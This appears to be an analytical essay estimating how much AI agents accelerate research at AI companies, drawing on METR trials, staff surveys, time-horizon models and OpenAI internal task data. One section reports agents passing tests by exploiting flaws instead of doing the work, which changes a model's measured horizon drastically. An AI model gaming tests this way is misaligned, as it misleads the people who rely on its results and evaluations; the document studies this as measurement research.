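Even if AI wrote the code instantly, a researcher who used to spend half her week coding could only double the time she spends on other work. Under the fixed recipe (σ = 0), she would then complete twice as much research, which would need twice as much code. Eight times as much code is therefore impossible in this model, and Kwa concludes from the figure that coding and other research work are not strict complements.

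This argument treats everything except coding as one input, but judgement is only part of that half of the week, which also includes meetings, writing and other work. If judgement took up only a tenth of the week and AI sped up all the rest, code output could rise almost tenfold even under a fixed recipe. But a fixed recipe also sets the amount of code per piece of research, so if code output were eight times as high, research output would have to be eight times as high too. That is double what even Anthropic's research staff estimated in March 2026.

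A more serious objection is that much of the new code may never contribute to research. Suppose the researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 on other work, and AI makes her coding 20 times as fast. She now codes for 8 hours, producing eight times as much code as before, and spends 32 hours on the other work. Under the fixed recipe, 1.6 times as much other work allows 1.6 times as much research, which needs only 1.6 times as much code. The remaining code, 6.4 times her old output, is surplus.

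This example meets both of Kwa's conditions, since the coding uplift is below 23 and coding takes up 20% of her time. Yet σ is zero, so her non-coding work is a strict bottleneck. The example breaks only the assumption that she uses her time well, since without the surplus code she could complete 1.9 times as much research instead of 1.6. Eight times as much code is therefore evidence against a strict limit only if most of that code is useful.

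Some of the code people write with AI is surplus. Kwa reports that people at METR build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or code that redoes all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code, which removes one motive for writing too much. But people may also write too much because they find coding with AI more fun than the work that would advance the research.

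Kwa argues that this code must be worth something. With AI, people at METR usually finish such tasks less than 25 times as fast as they would by hand. If they still think an hour on one is well spent, code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 1/25 as much as the core code they could have written in the hour they spent. This minimum is low, and it holds only if people judge the value of their own work correctly.

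### How the figure could be lower or higher

Useful code also varies in importance. A script that draws a chart matters less than code on which a large training run depends, and AI probably speeds up the script more. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds that are hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5). Kwa assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of that on low-stakes code.

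| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up, low-stakes code | Speed-up, high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

The uplift falls because much of the eightfold increase is now low-stakes code. This version is closer to a judgement limit than the original, since people probably check high-stakes code more carefully. But the cube root is an assumption, and agents might be slower at high-stakes code just because it is harder.

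AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI allowed. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person to about 4.4, and the researcher uplift in the two-kinds model to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level, and that figure has more than tripled since.

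Other corrections would raise the simple estimate. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, accepted that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa was drawing too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold increase is only about 2.7 times as much real code, and taking the square root gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also questioned which group of people the figure describes, since it covers contributors across the company and not only researchers. These objections are strong because two moderate discounts are enough to bring the uplift well below 2.

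### From researchers to the company

Kwa's research acceleration of about 1.8 comes from a formula by Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour means how fast everyone at the company works, in every activity. With the same chips, an uplift of 2.83 raises the pace by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5.

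In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt extends the formula from research on better algorithms to AI progress overall. Greenblatt thinks this research accounts for about two thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers do not change. The overall pace is therefore two thirds times the research acceleration, plus one third.

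| Researcher uplift | Research acceleration | Pace of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.2 |
| 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

Anthropic has said that AI fell well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. On Greenblatt's figures, an uplift of 2.8 would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is consistent with that statement. Kwa compares the statement with the figure of 1.8, which covers only part of overall progress.

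The exponents are rough. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and these would turn an uplift of 2.83 into a research acceleration of 2.1 or 1.4. In either case, under the formula, chips account for the whole gap between uplift and acceleration. A company whose researchers chose every experiment well would have the same gap, so the drop from 2.8 to 1.8 is not evidence of poor judgement.

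Growth in computing power also speeds up progress. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which on the same formula raises the pace of research about 1.6-fold a year. A company's research can therefore become much faster without crossing a threshold that counts only AI's contribution.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

Merged code is a very indirect measure of how much AI helps researchers, but researchers' own estimates can be wrong. In the early-2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

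Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, suspected that people need a lot of practice before these tools save them time. Another possible reason is that unfinished AI code can look finished. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of tasks from the trial, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. A developer may remember how quickly the code appeared and forget how long it took to fix.

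The slowdown was measured with tools that are now long out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new recruits, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

By then, however, the experiment was becoming unreliable. Many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each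 task had taken.

The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures suggest. METR treats the figures as very weak evidence of the speed-up's size, though its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent analysis, tried to account for differences between tasks and developers. The estimate rose from about 6% to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups.

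Some of this selection was already present in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large open-ended ones. The first trial may therefore also have understated how much AI helped, though that would not explain why developers were so wrong about the tasks they did submit.

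Neither trial can show much about whether unreliable judgement limits the automation of research. Developers chose the tasks and recorded how long each one took, so the results don't measure whether the tasks were worth doing.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. For three differently worded questions about value, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

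In an example from METR, AI cuts an engineer's time for a code change from five hours to one but does not help with documents, which take up the other half of her day. The work she now does would have taken her three times as long without AI, but if both kinds of work matter equally, her output is only 2.2 times as valuable as before.

The gap in the example arises because AI has not sped up the documents part of the job, which has nothing to do with judgement. The gap would be the same if the documents were meetings. A survey that finds a much larger gain in speed than in value is therefore consistent with a judgement limit, but also with many other slow steps.

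Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who put the increase at tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the resulting work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial, though they may have overcorrected for it or had work less suited to AI. The sample is also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

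The same respondents put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. People may recall past gains as unreliably as they estimate present ones, so these figures are at best weak evidence that the gains have not yet levelled off.

### The dispute over Anthropic's fourfold figure

In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI increased their output by 50%. In March 2026, the company polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. By autumn 2026, users of the company's best internal model reported a twelvefold gain.

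Greenblatt thinks a true fourfold uplift is very unlikely. The dispute is partly about what "fourfold" means. It could mean that AI helps as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which is close to researcher uplift as defined here. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim, because people now choose work that suits AI. Or it could mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which helps less than making the existing ones four times as fast.

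Anthropic asked about projects that people would have been working on regardless, which should have reduced this ambiguity. But METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of their new work when they answer. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4, since many respondents may not have considered such subtleties and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

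Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering. Greenblatt also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about it would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. On Kwa's simple model, an uplift of 1.55 means about 2.4 times as much useful code, so roughly 70% of the code merged in the second quarter would have to be padding or surplus. That is a large share, but only slightly more than Rush's two discounts remove.

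METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold, mostly because of AI. This fits Kwa's figure better than Greenblatt's, but the estimate is for October 2026, when Anthropic had stronger internal models than either Kwa or Greenblatt was considering.

Greenblatt also objects to how Anthropic converts uplift into progress. The company estimated that doubling its overall pace would require about ten times the fourfold uplift it observed. Taken literally, that is an uplift of about 40, whereas Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3. The formula would give 40 only if the exponent on labour were about 0.25 instead of 0.55. Either Anthropic thinks researchers' speed matters far less than Greenblatt does, or the fourfold figure does not measure their speed.

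Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. Before the Mythos poll, Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises this survey for steering people towards answering no. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. The lowest probability they could choose was "less than 50%", which covers everything from a remote possibility to nearly even odds. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who initially gave higher answers, to ask what they had meant.

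METR agreed that the model could not replace a researcher, mainly because of evidence from outside the survey. But it objected to treating that as proof that AI could not greatly accelerate research. METR argued that progress could still become massively faster if agents did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

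## How reliably agents finish real research tasks

Agents can take over all the engineering only if they can finish long tasks without help. METR measures how often they do this on test tasks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures for tasks their own researchers give to agents. The test results look far better than the company figures. Knowing how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer helps in comparing the two.

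### Why longer tasks fail more often

Suppose, as in Kremer's O-ring model, that a single wrong step ruins a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a ten-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 300-step task only 5% of the time. Real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, so their success depends on the rate of mistakes they don't repair. Halving that rate doubles the length of task they can finish half the time. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% per step would be hard to notice on a short task, but it raises the length they can finish half the time from 69 steps to 138.

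The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's time horizons in 2025. In Ord's model, the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of success then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

and the longest task that the agent finishes with probability p is h × log₂(1/p). A horizon of 27 hours at 50%, the top of METR's latest range, would mean about 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

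Measured success rates fall faster than Ord's model predicts. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Ord's model predicts 44 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, for which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

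METR itself fits a different curve, in which the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task doubles in length. The longest task at success rate p is then

t = h × [(1−p)/p]^(1/k)

where k describes how steeply the odds fall. The figures above imply a k of about 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows what a 27-hour horizon would mean at higher success rates under Ord's model and under METR's curve with each of these values.

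| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, k as for GPT-5 | METR's curve, k as for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes | 38 seconds |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

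Ord's model fits poorly because agents are not equally likely to fail tasks of the same length. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure per minute were the same for every task, only 3% to 7% of these tasks would have the same result in all six runs, but about two thirds did.

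A mixture of easy and hard tasks also explains the faster fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half. Its 50% horizon on the whole set is 2.6 hours. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 50 minutes, but the true figure is 38 minutes, because the hard tasks cause many failures even when they are short.

GPT-5's failures therefore depended more on the task than on luck, so retrying is less useful. But it also means people could rely on an agent that is mediocre on average if they learned which tasks it can do.

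### METR's latest time horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in METR's original data. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR had added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and that the models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement.

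The 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. METR describes the tasks in its earlier suite as self-contained and well specified, and most of them come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. An agent doesn't have to find out what a colleague meant or decide what would count as a good result. Agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm.

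Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes further differences that METR acknowledged in its original paper. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Research on a shared cluster often requires such care and punishes mistakes. An agent that guesses a setting wrongly in a test task can usually try again, but the same guess in a large training run might waste days of computing. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because success has also risen on the messier tasks inside OpenAI, but the objection is a good reason to be cautious about the number of hours.

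The hours also depend on whom METR times. It times skilled professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to each project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who has worked on the same code for a year would often finish much sooner.

In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and the others relied on estimates. With so few long tasks, the margins of error are wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66.

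How cheating is scored can affect test results even more than the choice of tasks. Agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work, and METR normally counts such attempts as failures. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on whether these attempts counted as failures.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
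|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. The first row is the most relevant to reliability, because a researcher who asks for a working program can't use one that only fools the tests. But an agent that cheats on a task may have been able to do it without cheating, so the 11.3-hour figure may understate its capability.

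The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in METR's figures for how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's human times were all double the true values, every model's horizon would halve and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for example because METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

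### Success rates inside OpenAI

The figures in OpenAI's November 2026 report avoid many of these problems because they describe tasks that researchers actually gave their agents. The report estimates how often agents completed such tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

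The rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, but in October agents still failed at more than half of the tasks in both groups. Each failure wastes the agent's time, and somebody also has to notice it and then repair or repeat the work.

The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. The next table gives figures from an OpenAI study, two of them taken from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

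| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run trained models and serve them to users | 25% |

Differences this large make failures partly predictable, so a team can leave an agent to monitor a training run and supervise it more closely when it writes serving code. But about one monitoring attempt in five still fails, and if the agent misses a fault in an expensive run, the team may not find out until much later.

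Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, TechRadar reports. They did worse at code than at prose, even though a computer can check code more easily. One possible reason is that writing a status update takes less time than building a system. Another is that mistakes in prose are easier to miss, so a fluent summary with a wrong conclusion may be counted as a success.

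### How OpenAI counts a success

Whether such a summary passes depends on how OpenAI sorts the outcomes. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify each task's outcome by looking for evidence of how the task had ended. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person, but nobody timed people on them. If the estimates were double the true times, tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group would actually take people two to four hours.

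OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common where results are hard to check, so the remaining sample may over-represent tasks whose results are easy to check. The September chart also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which removes the noisiest figures.

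The September and November reports should not be joined into one series, because OpenAI changed its method between them and seems to have treated human help differently. In September, a task could count as successful even if a person had stepped in, as happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures describe what agents completed on their own. If agents succeeded at 30% of these tasks by the September definition, they would have completed fewer than 15% without help.

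Ord's model shows why an intervention can help so much. An agent with a half-life of four hours finishes an eight-hour task 25% of the time. If a person checks the work halfway through and fixes any errors, only the second half has to go well, and the success rate rises to 50%. But a researcher may also step in because she is impatient or has changed her mind about what she wants, and the agent might have succeeded without her. The share of tasks with an intervention is therefore an upper limit on the share that needed one.

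OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The success rate will rise if people stop delegating tasks that agents do badly, even if the agents stay the same, and fall if people come to trust agents with harder work. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length corrects for some of this, but a two-hour task in October may be vaguer or more difficult than one in March. OpenAI also paused some of its training in the summer, which may have changed the mix of tasks again.

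### Naam's case that real horizons are minutes

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success on internal tasks with its Gemini Argon release, but it covers a single period and so can't show a trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses this chart and OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks and forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI.

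Naam compares these figures with projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Among the models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five points on the index, so the index can be used to roughly estimate the horizon of newer models. This gives about six hours for Google's model, 41 times as long as its figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI's, 33 times as long. The gap is even larger for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the scenario, agents can by now complete software tasks several months long, which Naam calculates is more than 100 times too long. AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts.

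Part of the gap comes from the projections. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart in Naam's article is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. The four-hour figure is somewhat out of date, so the true gap is probably between these multiples and Naam's.

Experts' speed on their own work could explain much of the rest. Naam mentions estimates that someone who specialises in a task may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. A 27-hour task on METR's scale might then take a company's own researcher as little as 2.7 hours. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so the two sources could agree at the 50% level if the factor is ten and OpenAI's time estimates refer to such an expert. At the 80% level, the same correction would shrink Naam's gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold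 and 4-fold.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to flawed tasks, such as those that are ambiguous or impossible, or where the tools break. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. In Ord's model, this cuts the measured 80% horizon by almost half but the 50% horizon by only 15%. If 20% were impossible, a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and any real agent's 80% horizon would be zero. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for these problems and reports that they do not change the overall conclusions much.

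It is still unclear how well people would do on the same tasks. Some of these failures are the agent's fault, because a good agent should ask what a vague request means, as a human researcher can. But people also misunderstand requests and run into broken tools. The "80% at 16 minutes" figure shows how far users can rely on an agent, but without a human success rate, it can't show how far the agent falls short of a colleague.

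OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure. The horizons in the table are calculated from those rates and the geometric midpoint of each group, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Ord's model gives a separate horizon for each group, while METR's curve uses both groups at once.

| Horizon | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, March 2026 | 1.3 to 1.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
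| 50%, October 2026 | 2.5 to 3.7 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 80%, March 2026 | 26 to 37 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 80%, October 2026 | 49 to 72 minutes | 16 minutes |

METR's curve happens to give the same 16 minutes as Naam, though without adjusting for bad requests. The more generous model gives about an hour. On either estimate, researchers at OpenAI cannot hand over half a day's work and expect it to be done correctly four times out of five. Naam's description of the present level is therefore broadly correct, although whether "minutes" is right depends on the shape of the curve.

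A test outside the AI companies supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two models that scored highest on Epoch AI's own index.

### How fast the gap could close

Naam also argues that real horizons are falling further behind the forecasts, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicts. The rough calculation partly supports this. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew 1.9-fold under Ord's model and 2.6-fold under METR's curve, doubling every five to seven and a half months. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, as in METR's trend, it would have grown almost fourfold. Agents at OpenAI are improving quickly on long tasks, but probably more slowly than on METR's tests.

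At 80% success, the choice of curve matters much more. The horizon nearly doubles in those seven months under Ord's model, but grows only 1.3-fold, from 13 minutes to 16, under METR's curve. The slow growth could be real, if agents have learned to do many long tasks but still fail some short ones. It could also come from unclear requests and broken tools, which would keep the 80% horizon low however good the agents became. On METR's own tasks, which have few such problems, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

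A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the 80% horizon at OpenAI doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the level that benchmarks already suggest in about a year and a half. At five to seven and a half months per doubling, it would take two to three years. If the horizon kept growing only 1.3-fold every seven months, it would take nearly eight years. The slowest rate is the least certain, because it comes from extending a curve for two-to-eight-hour tasks down to 15-minute tasks.

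## How well AI chooses questions and assesses results

Success rates on tasks that researchers give to AI agents leave out much of research judgement, because the researcher still chooses the direction, interprets the result and decides what is worth reporting. Researchers tested AI on all three in 2026, with very different results.

### Choosing a direction

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven new papers on language processing and let them decide what to investigate next. Each model, working alone or as a team of copies, proposed five small experiments per paper, ranked them, and forecast whether each would pass a threshold set in advance. Other agents then ran every experiment, including the lowest-ranked, and AI judges assessed the results.

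The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all started with the same check, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The agents were worse at ranking experiments than at proposing them. In 38% of cases, an agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had listed first would have worked about as well. The top-ranked experiment did 3 percentage points better, with an interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better. Agents tended to list obvious experiments first and then rank their experiments in roughly the order they had listed them.

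Poor ranking hardly matters for experiments this small, because an agent working alone could propose and run five of them for about $15, so a team could run them all. It becomes a problem when one experiment occupies a cluster for a week.

No people took Kanke's test, so it can't show whether researchers rank their own ideas any better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with experienced AI safety researchers. The researchers scored AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and estimated that another researcher would prefer the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most models were close to chance.

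Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The human figure is higher than it would be for ordinary decisions, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which researchers were confident and clearly favoured one proposal. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. People seem to be better than current models at spotting a clearly stronger proposal, but their judgement is not a reliable standard for close decisions.

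AI proposals can also be judged against what researchers go on to publish. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, then compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers published in those fields in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the papers only 18% as well as the papers matched each other. They shared problems and motivations with the papers far more often than they shared methods. Most of the models were small or old, so the best agents might do better.

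An unpublished idea could still be good, so Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 papers and proposals without telling them which were papers and which were proposals. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
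| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |

The gap in expected success was even wider, at 26 points, for papers and proposals with no counterpart in the other group. That suggests the unusual AI ideas were mostly weak rather than ahead of their time. However, reviewers recognised 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores. Published papers also have an advantage because their ideas have usually already survived some experiments.

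Experts can misjudge ideas too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of work on research agents, describes a study in which experts judged AI ideas more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models screen ideas, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals. Kanke reports that the models were strongly biased towards approval.

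AI can help choose among candidate solutions when the problem is fixed and solutions can be scored. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict which of an agent's candidate solutions was most promising. This raised the agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments.

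### Reading a result

An agent can only interpret the results it chooses to collect. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 had to discover a law by choosing what to measure. If its early measurements missed a narrow feature of the law, its best candidate formulas were all smooth and agreed across the gap, so it had little reason to measure there. It found the true law in all ten trials in which it took at least three measurements across the interval containing the feature.

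In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) jointly tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. To separate these skills from coding, they had each model describe its experiments in words, and the same coding agent implemented them for every participant. The model then read the resulting report and decided what to try next. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, to get the best score on one of eight research tasks, such as choosing training data. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

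Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently each participant used the chip. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025.

This is strong evidence that AI has some research judgement. On a well-defined problem with quick feedback, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than the best of a few experts. But final scores grew much more slowly than efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months. A model that passes the expert's best score after 17 hours has a multiplier of about 2.3, even if it makes no further progress.

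The models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. Jaffe and Sherburn's review of transcripts found that in the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and an agent tries 20 useless changes once each. By luck alone, the change that scores best will look about 1.9 points better than it is. If the agent adopts it, the next experiments will build on a change that does nothing. The weakness probably did less harm in these tasks than it would elsewhere, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with little noise in the scoring.

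A review of 540 of the models' final submissions found none with a newly invented component. The experts didn't invent any either. Of their submissions, 92% tuned or combined known methods, and the rest modified an existing method. The test shows that models can compete with experts at this sort of work, but not which would do better at work that needs a new idea.

### Deciding what is worth reporting

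In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent's judgement over a whole research project. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for chips. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and one of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper.

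The agents did the engineering competently. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the same model had a compute multiplier of 0.84, close to the expert baseline. It could choose experiments well when it had a score to improve, but not when it had to work out which experiments would answer a question.

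Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other was trying to detect when new data differ from the data a model can handle. It tried several signals inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which its grader called a "huge leap".

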